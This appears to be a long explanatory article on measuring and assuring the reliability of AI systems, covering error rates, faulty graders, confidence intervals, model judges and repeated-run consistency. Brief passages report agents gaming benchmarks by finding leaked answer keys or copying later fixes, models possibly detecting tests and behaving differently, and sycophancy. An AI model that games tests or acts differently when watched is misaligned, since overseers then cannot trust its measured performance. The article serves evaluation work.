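# The Reliability of AI Outputs: How It Is Measured and Assured, and What It Costs

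## What it means for an AI system's output to be reliable

An AI system is reliable to the degree that people can depend on what it produces. A reliable system gives correct outputs often enough for the purpose at hand, still gives them when a task is reworded, reports high confidence only where it is usually right, and does limited damage when it fails. Reliability has become more important with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many of these models now work as agents, using tools such as databases, browsers and payment systems over many steps instead of giving a single answer.

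*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Respondents were concerned about both wrong answers and the work of checking for them. One kind of error is hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Anthropic's Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance. Other errors, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, involve no false statement.

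### Runs, graders and error rates

A run is one attempt by a system at one task, from input to final output. A grader is an answer key, a program, a person or another model used to decide whether that output is correct. The error rate is the share of outputs on a stated set of tasks that the grader marks wrong.

A fictional retailer, with invented figures, uses an agent to decide refund requests. On each run the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and approves or refuses the refund. A decision is correct if an experienced employee would make the same one under the written policy. The agent handles 10,000 requests a day and decides 95% of them correctly, so it makes 500 wrong decisions a day. Each run costs $0.05, each wrong decision costs $40, and each check by a human costs $3.

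The 5% depends on the grader, and graders can be wrong. τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service, originally had 50 airline tasks, and an audit found flawed answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24 of them. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same agents were significantly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Automatic graders can also accept wrong answers. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, consistently answered *The Gangster* when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, which was *The Kentuckian*. The paper's grader accepts any answer whose word overlap with the reference is at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two titles overlap by 0.5 because they share the word "The", so the grader would accept the wrong answer if the model gave only the title.

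The set of tasks matters just as much. Kalai and colleagues define the error rate of a model as the probability that an output drawn from it falls in the set of errors. For a test with several kinds of question, that probability is a weighted average:

error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where each e is the error rate on one kind of question and each w is the share of that kind in the test. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, which appear again and again in training data, and often hallucinate about the birthdays of obscure people. Suppose a model errs on 1% of questions about capitals and 41% of questions about birthdays. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 21%. With nine questions about capitals for each birthday, the rate is 5%. The model has not changed, and someone who saw only one of the two figures would badly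 misjudge it.

Engineers call the mix of demands a system faces in use its operational profile. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats the match between test inputs and that profile as a major concern of evaluation. If the retailer measured its 95% on routine returns, the figure is a poor guide to how well the system handles disputed deliveries in December.

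### How engineers separate reliability from average performance

Even a sound error rate on the right tasks is an average, and engineers who build aircraft controls or reactor protection require more than a good average. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. They consider a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", with separate limits on frequency and severity. Within dependability, they distinguish reliability in the narrow sense, which is continuity of correct service, from safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences, so a railway signal stuck at red is safe but unreliable.

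An average can mislead when a system is rarely used. An emergency shutdown valve at a chemical plant does nothing for years and then has to close, so its share of trouble-free hours is close to 100% whether or not it will close when needed. *Control systems*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, therefore expresses the likelihood of failure for such systems as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. For systems in frequent or continuous use, it uses a failure rate per hour. The guidance defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety function under all stated conditions within a stated period.

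IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades reliability in four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* explains that level 4 is for protection against the highest risks. Each level allows one-tenth the probability of dangerous failure allowed by the level below it. A failure that leaves the plant in a safe state does not count as dangerous.

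The classical definition of reliability is the chance that a system will do its job for a set length of time, in stated conditions, without failing. Rabanser and colleagues find that each part of this definition is difficult to apply directly to AI agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, for instance by skipping an identity check for a caller who turns out to be genuine, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. An agent with web access meets demands that nobody listed in advance. The conditions also shift as software, data and users change. The researchers offer their own measures as a working substitute until better definitions exist. The difficulty is smaller for the refund assistant than for a general web agent, because the retailer has a written policy and a log of past requests to test against.

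### Four properties of a reliable agent

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and found the same four concerns under different names. They turned these into twelve metrics for agents. They call the fourth concern safety, by which they mean only the severity of failures; "bounded harm" is a less ambiguous name.

| Property | What it asks | Engineering practice | Example of a failure in the refund assistant |
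|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task give the same result each time? | Flight-critical software must behave deterministically | One run approves a claim and the next run refuses it |
| Robustness | Does performance hold when conditions change? | Aviation tests expose equipment to vibration and extreme temperatures | A valid claim fails because the customer worded it unusually |
| Predictability | Can people tell in advance which cases will fail? | Nuclear risk assessments list failure modes and estimate their probabilities | The assistant reports high confidence in a misread policy |
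| Bounded harm | How bad are the failures that do occur? | Aviation reserves its strictest targets for catastrophic failures | A refund of $4,000 goes out in place of one for $40 |

Two systems can have the same error rate but differ in reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research, that accuracy concerns how often a system fails, while reliability concerns how it fails. Suppose one version of the refund assistant always fails on orders paid by gift card, which make up 5% of requests, and handles everything else correctly. Another version has a one-in-twenty chance of failing on any request. Both are right 95% of the time. The retailer can eliminate the first version's errors by sending gift-card orders to an employee. It has no such remedy for the second version, which may give opposite answers to two customers with identical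 claims.

Severity also needs to be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues compare two hypothetical file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. They measure this difference by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the breach. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide a 1% chance of catastrophe in the average.

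If a system were always right, accuracy would be all that mattered, because the system would also be perfectly consistent. At any lower accuracy, what an operator can do about the remaining errors depends on their pattern.

### Reliability, trust and good intentions

A person can trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. An Air Canada customer accepted such dependence when the airline's chatbot told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and he bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral. Nothing in the chatbot's answer warned him that his trust was misplaced. The airline refused the refund because its policy ruled it out, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him damages.

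A system's reliability is also separate from its goals. As Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can be consistent, robust and well aware of its own limits while working towards something its user does not want. A refund assistant that its developers tuned to save money, for example, could consistently refuse valid claims. These refusals would count as errors if the grader followed the written policy, but not if it rewarded low payouts. Avižienis and colleagues account for such cases by counting it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification misdescribes the system's purpose.

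An AI system can cause harm through ordinary inconsistency, even without bad goals. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, cites New York City's government chatbot, which gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question.

### Why language models vary and err

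At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves chance, by design. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits varied outputs with better fluency and creativity, and with more correct answers on reasoning tasks. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*. The model correctly named John Astin every time when the software always picked the most probable token, but sometimes named Ted Cassidy when the software sampled at random.

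Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness, but the output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and on a busy server that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the temperature set to zero wherever a model allowed it, and the agents still often succeeded on one run and failed on another.

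Gaps in a model's knowledge cause errors that asking the same question again may not reveal. Training data contain mistakes and stop at a cutoff date, and many facts appear in them only once. In a simplified mathematical setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the data, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after only its initial training. Later training can reduce such errors, but it can introduce others. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes how training on human feedback produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which is a hazard when a customer is arguing for a refund.

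Some requests have no single right answer because they leave something out. "I want my money back for the shoes" is ambiguous if the customer bought two pairs. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 matched sets of questions, in which one version of each question lacks the context needed to answer it. Here the grader gives credit only for a request for clarification, and marks any definite answer wrong even if it happens to be right. Another version, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," allows several correct answers, so a model's answer can vary from run to run without being wrong.

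Taparia and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each cause: a clarifying question for an ambiguous request, a search of outside sources for a gap in knowledge, and different sampling settings for random variation. Telling the causes apart is harder in practice. On trivia questions, they found a failure rate of 17% where answers changed least under rewording and repetition and 83% where they changed most, though their loose grader may have missed some errors. The same signals barely predicted mistakes on school mathematics problems, and their measure of knowledge gaps predicted mistakes on the trivia questions no better than chance.

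### Reviewed and unattended use

How much unreliability an operator can tolerate depends on what happens to an output next. When a programmer reads an assistant's suggestion before accepting it, a bad suggestion wastes some time and is annoying. Rabanser and colleagues credit this review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. When an agent issues refunds or changes a database without human review, its output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If an employee must approve each of the refund assistant's decisions, the employee can correct the 500 wrong ones each day before money is wrongly paid or withheld.

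Reviewers make mistakes too. When plant operators must respond to an alarm, HSE typically assumes that they will fail one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It accepts a failure rate of one in a hundred only where exceptional care has gone into alarms, instructions and training. These figures come from control rooms and may not apply to an employee who reads refund decisions all day. That employee might do worse, since only one decision in 20 is wrong and the wrong ones are written as fluently as the correct ones.

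Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that in unattended, high-stakes work, the pattern of failures matters until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. That range is their judgement rather than a measured threshold. A retailer that loses $40 on each mistake could reasonably accept lower accuracy than a hospital or a power station, provided no single mistake can cost much more.

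## Estimating an error rate from tests

The retailer cannot directly observe that its refund assistant decides 95% of requests correctly, so it has to estimate the figure. It chooses some requests, runs the assistant on each, has a grader mark the decisions, and calculates the share marked correct. Each step can introduce error. Testing more requests reduces the error from chance, but not the error from a bad grader, leaked answers or the wrong kind of request.

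### Choosing the tasks

Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they pick tasks, according to *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The retailer wants to know what share of future refund requests the assistant will decide correctly. A random sample from the log of recent requests suits that purpose, but cases picked from memory would be unrepresentative because employees tend to remember the odd ones.

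Developers also need to set aside some tasks that they don't look at while they improve the system. If they reword the assistant's instructions until it handles certain requests well, its score on those requests will overstate how well it handles new ones. The Network's guide recommends three sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at before the final test. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a retailer with a large log of requests can set aside as many as the final test needs.

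### Standard errors and sample sizes

Suppose the assistant decides a share p of n randomly drawn requests correctly. Another draw would give a slightly different share. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of p is a 95% confidence interval. If the retailer repeated the test many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score, which is routine in other sciences but was rare in AI. For a measured accuracy of 95%, the formula gives:

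| Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval for accuracy | Wrong decisions a day, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 points | 90.7% to 99.3% | 73 to 927 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 93.6% to 96.4% | 365 to 635 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 points | 94.6% to 95.4% | 457 to 543 |

If each wrong decision costs $40, a test of 100 requests leaves the retailer unsure whether errors cost it about $3,000 or $37,000 a day. Halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

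The formula is an approximation that works poorly when a test contains few errors. Wilson's interval works better for small counts. With five errors in 100 tasks, it gives a range of 88.8% to 97.8% for accuracy. When there are no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so tests for very rare failures need other methods.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one problem into several languages. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of its questions wrong together. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same cluster:

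clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks i and j within a cluster. If the scores in a cluster rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test it was only 10% larger.

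The retailer would face the same problem if it took 100 real requests and reworded each one ten ways. If all ten versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 results give no more information than 100 would, and the standard error is 2.18 points instead of 0.69.

Running each task several times has a similar limit. With K runs of each of n tasks, the squared standard error is:

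(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n

The variance between tasks is how much success rates differ from one task to another, and the variance within tasks is how much repeated runs of the same task differ. Extra runs reduce only the variance within tasks. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running every task twice instead of once removes a third of the total variance, running it four times removes half, and no number of runs removes more than two-thirds.

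The two versions of the refund assistant described earlier show both extremes. If the assistant fails only on gift-card orders, running the same 100 requests ten times leaves the standard error at 2.18 points. Those ten runs are as informative as single runs of 1,000 requests if it fails at random. The retailer does not know beforehand which kind of system it has, so testing new requests is safer than repeating old ones. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for new requests. In Miller's true/false example, a temperature of zero removes the variance within tasks but triples the variance between them.

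Repeated runs are enough to measure a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty to estimates of generalized accuracy but not of benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. The retailer needs generalized accuracy because its future requests are not in its test.

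### Comparing two versions

A developer offers the retailer a new version of the assistant. On the same 1,000 requests, the old version decides 950 correctly and the new one 960. If the retailer treats these as two separate tests and adds their squared standard errors, it estimates an improvement of 1.0 percentage point, give or take 1.8, so the new version could be worse.

A paired comparison sets the two versions' results side by side for each request. Suppose both versions fail on 38 requests, only the old one fails on 12, and only the new one fails on 2. The 986 requests on which the versions agree contribute almost no variation to the difference. The standard error falls from 0.93 to 0.37 points, and the improvement becomes 1.0 point, give or take 0.7. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no further runs. It does require that both systems run on the same tasks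 and tend to fail on the same ones.

The same calculation shows how large a test must be before anyone pays for it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the per-task difference and d is the smallest improvement worth detecting. The two constants set the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real improvement of size d at 80%. With the figures above, v is 0.0139, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 1,090 requests. In Miller's example, where scores vary more, detecting a three-point improvement takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

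Comparisons between models are also uncertain because a model's results depend partly on its scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies its tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and scored how dependable their rankings were, from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models do better in one scaffold and others in another. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the scores for model rankings would have risen by at most 0.10. The retailer tests a complete system, so this problem does not affect its own figure, but that figure would be a poor guide to how the same model performs inside another company's software.

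### Faulty answer keys

None of these calculations allows for mistakes by the grader. If the answer key is wrong, a larger test only narrows the interval around an incorrect error rate.

Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench's 50 airline tasks raised measured accuracy and, for most agents, also improved measured calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Measured consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that faulty and ambiguous airline tasks had caused leading agents' pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed, to be underestimated by nearly 50%. Faulty tasks lower this measure sharply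 because a single undeserved failure means the five runs no longer count as a success.

Similar faults occur outside customer service, as in ELT-Bench, which asks agents to build data pipelines. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) examined the tasks an agent had failed and found that 83% contained at least one error caused by the benchmark. For some columns of data, no reasonable calculation reproduced the answer key. Correcting the benchmark raised the agent's score from 22.7% (46 of 203 data models) to 32.5% (66 of 203).

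Graders can also pass runs that should fail. Many agent benchmarks check the final state of a database, and *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the correct solution changes nothing in the database. On these tasks, an agent that does nothing gets the same grade as one that does the task correctly. A retailer that checked only whether money had moved would have the same problem with every refund the assistant should refuse, because an assistant that crashed halfway would also pass.

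### How well automated graders agree with experts

Programs can check a refund's amount, but not whether an explanation to a customer is accurate and complete. Testers often give such work to a model judge, a language model that grades outputs. A model judge is much cheaper than a person, but it also makes mistakes.

For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts spent 89 hours reading the full records of 496 agent runs on four benchmarks. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%. Grading programs rejected valid solutions that differed from the expected one, while model judges sometimes credited work that the agent had not done. Model judges were also inconsistent. On LiveMCPBench, which uses a model judge, 23 evaluations of one unchanged setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The researchers propose that programs check all the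 facts first and that a model judge assess only qualities such as clarity, with no power to overturn a failed check. A grader built this way agreed with experts 95.5% of the time.

*Benchmark Factory* (November 2026) reports a smaller and more recent review. Engineers examined 58 verdicts by an automated grader on AI-written code changes and considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed the agent for missing details that the task description had left out, so part of the fault lay with the tasks. The 58 verdicts came from only 30 tasks, and the 95% interval for the correct share, which allows for this clustering, runs from 53% to 83%. Only one engineer rated each task, so the review does not measure how often engineers would have disagreed.

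### Correcting a judged score

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. The judge's true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Suppose the retailer's judge accepts 96% of correct refund decisions and 20% of wrong ones. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the judge will accept

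0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.922

of its decisions. The retailer would conclude that the assistant makes 780 wrong decisions a day, when it makes 500. There are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the judge's occasional rejection of good work outweighs its frequent acceptance of bad work. For a weak system the bias runs the other way. With this judge, scores are too low when true accuracy is above 83% and too high when it is below.

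Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the calculation, using a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true accuracy = (share accepted − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here this gives (0.922 − 0.20) / (0.96 − 0.20) = 0.95.

In practice the retailer has to estimate the judge's two rates from a sample that people have marked. Suppose an employee marks 500 random decisions, at $3 each, and finds 470 correct. The judge accepts 451 of those 470 and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, or 91.4% of the 500. The judge then marks 10,000 other decisions and accepts 92.2%.

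Prediction-powered inference, another way to use the same data, takes the judge's score on the large set and adds the employee's score minus the judge's on the small one, which gives 92.2% + (94.0% − 91.4%) = 94.8%. A refinement, PPI++, which Fiedler (2026) examines in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from the employee's score and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's two scores. The fraction that minimises the standard error here is about 0.52, so the estimate is 94.0% + 0.52 × (92.2% − 91.4%) = 94.4%.

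| Method | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 decisions | 92.2% | 0.27 points |
| Employee alone, 500 decisions | 94.0% | 1.06 points |
| Correction by the judge's two rates | 95.1% | 1.28 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 94.8% | 1.03 points |
| PPI++ | 94.4% | 0.83 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest standard error, and it is the only method whose 95% interval misses the true figure of 95%. Among the other methods, PPI++ has the smallest standard error. To match its precision without a judge, the employee would have to mark about 825 decisions instead of 500.

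Correcting for the judge's two rates gave a less precise estimate than using human marking alone. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which this happens. By their formula, if the true accuracy is 95%, a judge must be right about 96% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs for the correction to beat human marking alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

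The correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the share of correct decisions in the sample differs from the share in use, as it would if the retailer gave the employee mostly suspicious decisions to see more errors. Lee and colleagues show that this difference biases prediction-powered inference, while their correction stays accurate as long as the judge's two rates stay the same.

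Fiedler's results suggest that testers should check this condition each time. To save on human marking, some testers measure a judge's rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. Fiedler had a large Mistral model judge biology answers by two smaller models. The gap between the judge's true and false positive rates, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. With shared rates, a corrected comparison on biology questions identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. A retailer that changes the model behind its assistant should therefore have an employee mark a fresh sample.

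### Leaked answers

A score can also be too high because the system found the answers instead of working them out. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on a set of questions, many of which require web browsing. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three ways agents could find GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in the same file as the question, in a folder the agent could open. The names of attached files included the benchmark's name, which gave the agent a term to search for. Some websites hosted copies of the whole answer key, and agents visited them in many cases. The researchers removed the answers from the file and the benchmark's name from the file paths, and blocked the common sites hosting the key. They also found faults that had lowered scores, including a missing software component that made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

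Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from other benchmarks. Agents in hacking exercises found the solutions on blogs, and coding agents copied fixes from later versions of the software they were meant to repair. A pass rate does not reveal this, so the researchers argue that testers must read the logs of what agents did.

Test answers can also enter a model's training data, and no log of the test will show that this happened. The usual defence is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme whose data developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

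The retailer's own test could leak answers, because its tasks are past requests and the order records may already show whether an employee granted the refund. If the assistant copies the recorded outcome in 40% of the tasks and decides the rest with 90% accuracy, it will score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 94%. New requests have no recorded outcome to copy, so its accuracy on them would drop to 90%. The retailer can prevent the leak by restoring each record to its state on the day the customer wrote.

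### From test tasks to real use

Even a clean test with a sound grader measures performance only on test tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which the people who maintain software projects would have rejected half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. Maintainers also care about matters such as readability, which the test's automated checks don't measure.

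Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The International Network's guide warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unstated awareness is an unsolved problem. A simulated customer who writes tidy paragraphs and never changes the subject could reveal the test. Real messages from the log are safer, but a log from spring will contain few disputed deliveries like those in December. The retailer can sample each kind of request separately and weight the results by the expected mix of requests, and it can keep checking a sample of live decisions after release.

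The retailer should report what it tested and how, along with the accuracy figure. For the refund assistant, it might write: "94.4% of decisions correct (95% interval 92.8% to 96.0%), based on 500 requests marked by an employee and 10,000 marked by a model judge, all drawn at random from November's log, with one run per request." It should also give the versions and settings of the assistant and the judge, and state how it counted requests that the assistant passed to an employee. Readers can then convert the interval into 400 to 720 wrong decisions a day, and check whether November resembles the month they are planning for.

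## Consistency across repeated runs and changed conditions

The retailer's accuracy figure of 94.4% comes from one run per request. It does not show whether the refund assistant would decide the same request the same way tomorrow, or after the customer reworded it. To find out, testers have to repeat tasks, vary the wording and conditions, and measure how much the results change.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

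Programmers who use a model to write code can often run automatic tests on each attempt and keep one that passes, so the useful measure for them is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. A customer service agent usually gets one attempt per customer and needs to succeed with every customer. For this kind of work, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*. It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

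Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of runs. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the other 10%.

| | One run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agent A's 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. A programmer who can check eight attempts would prefer Agent A, but an airline that needs eight customers with the same problem to get the same correct answer would prefer Agent B.

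A tester who runs a task n times and counts c successes can estimate both measures without bias:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the refund assistant succeeds on four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% gives 64%, and this shortcut is too high on average. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

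How fast pass^k falls as k increases also shows how failures are spread across tasks. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. A 61% chance of success on every task would have given a pass^8 of about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer model on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where pass^k fell from 81.6% for one run to 56.1% for four. Equal chances on every task would have given 44% for four runs.

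τ-bench changes the conversation as well as repeating it. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero, but a second model played the customer at a temperature of 1, so the customer's messages differed from run to run. A low pass^k on this test combines the agent's own variation with its sensitivity to what the customer writes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to sets of related questions. It has 136 families of four short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and 18 models were run on each question six times. The strictest measure is the chance that all 16 answers are correct when a model answers each of a family's four questions four times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly but averaged 85.8% on this measure. If each answer had an independent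 97% chance of being correct, they would have scored 61%, so their mistakes were concentrated in certain families.

Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so these are not a fair sample of easy questions. They are also harder for people than they look. Individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, which is a lower share than the best models got right across the whole set.

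### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Outputs still vary at temperature zero because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of digits, so with three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the common explanation that the order changes in language models because the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work unpredictably. When the lab's engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

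The lab found that batching was the main cause. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The server would give identical answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user controls what the others send.

The engineers sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This difference was harmless because both are true, but a near-tie between "approve" and "refuse" in the refund assistant would be more serious.

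Batch-invariant computation removes this variation by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the normal method, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after improving one component.

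LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version of deterministic inference for SGLang, a widely available program for running models. This version slowed the program by 34% on average, and by 25% to 45% in most tests. LMSYS recommended the feature mainly for debugging and reproducing results. It also lets users repeat the random choices made at higher temperatures, so that a varied answer can be reproduced exactly.

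Identical answers can still be wrong. If the refund assistant misapplies the policy to a message, then with batch-invariant computation it will make the same mistake every time it receives that message. This helps engineers, who can replay the mistake and look for its cause. But two customers with the same claim rarely write the same message, and batch-invariant computation does not make their results agree.

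### How the Princeton study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. Besides asking agents how confident they were, they tested them in four ways:

- **Repetition.** Each agent ran each task five times.
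- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. All the original information had to remain.
- **Tool faults.** Software made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, imitating timeouts, server errors and similar problems.
- **Changed formats.** The researchers renamed data fields, rearranged responses and rewrote dates and times, for example "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM".

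They turned the results into scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges below come from the leaderboard on Princeton University's tracker, which includes the final version's corrections.

| Score | Formula | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | 0.55–0.87 |
| Mix of actions | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs | 0.77–0.90 |
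| Order of actions | 1 − average of (edit distance ÷ length of the longer run) | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource consistency | exp(−average of (standard deviation ÷ mean)) | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness to tool faults | accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | accuracy with rewording ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 | 0.76–0.96 |

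### Results of repeated runs

With five runs, a task scores 1 for outcome consistency if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The best score, 0.87, therefore means that an agent had mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks. The lowest, 0.55, means mixed results on about half of the tasks or more.

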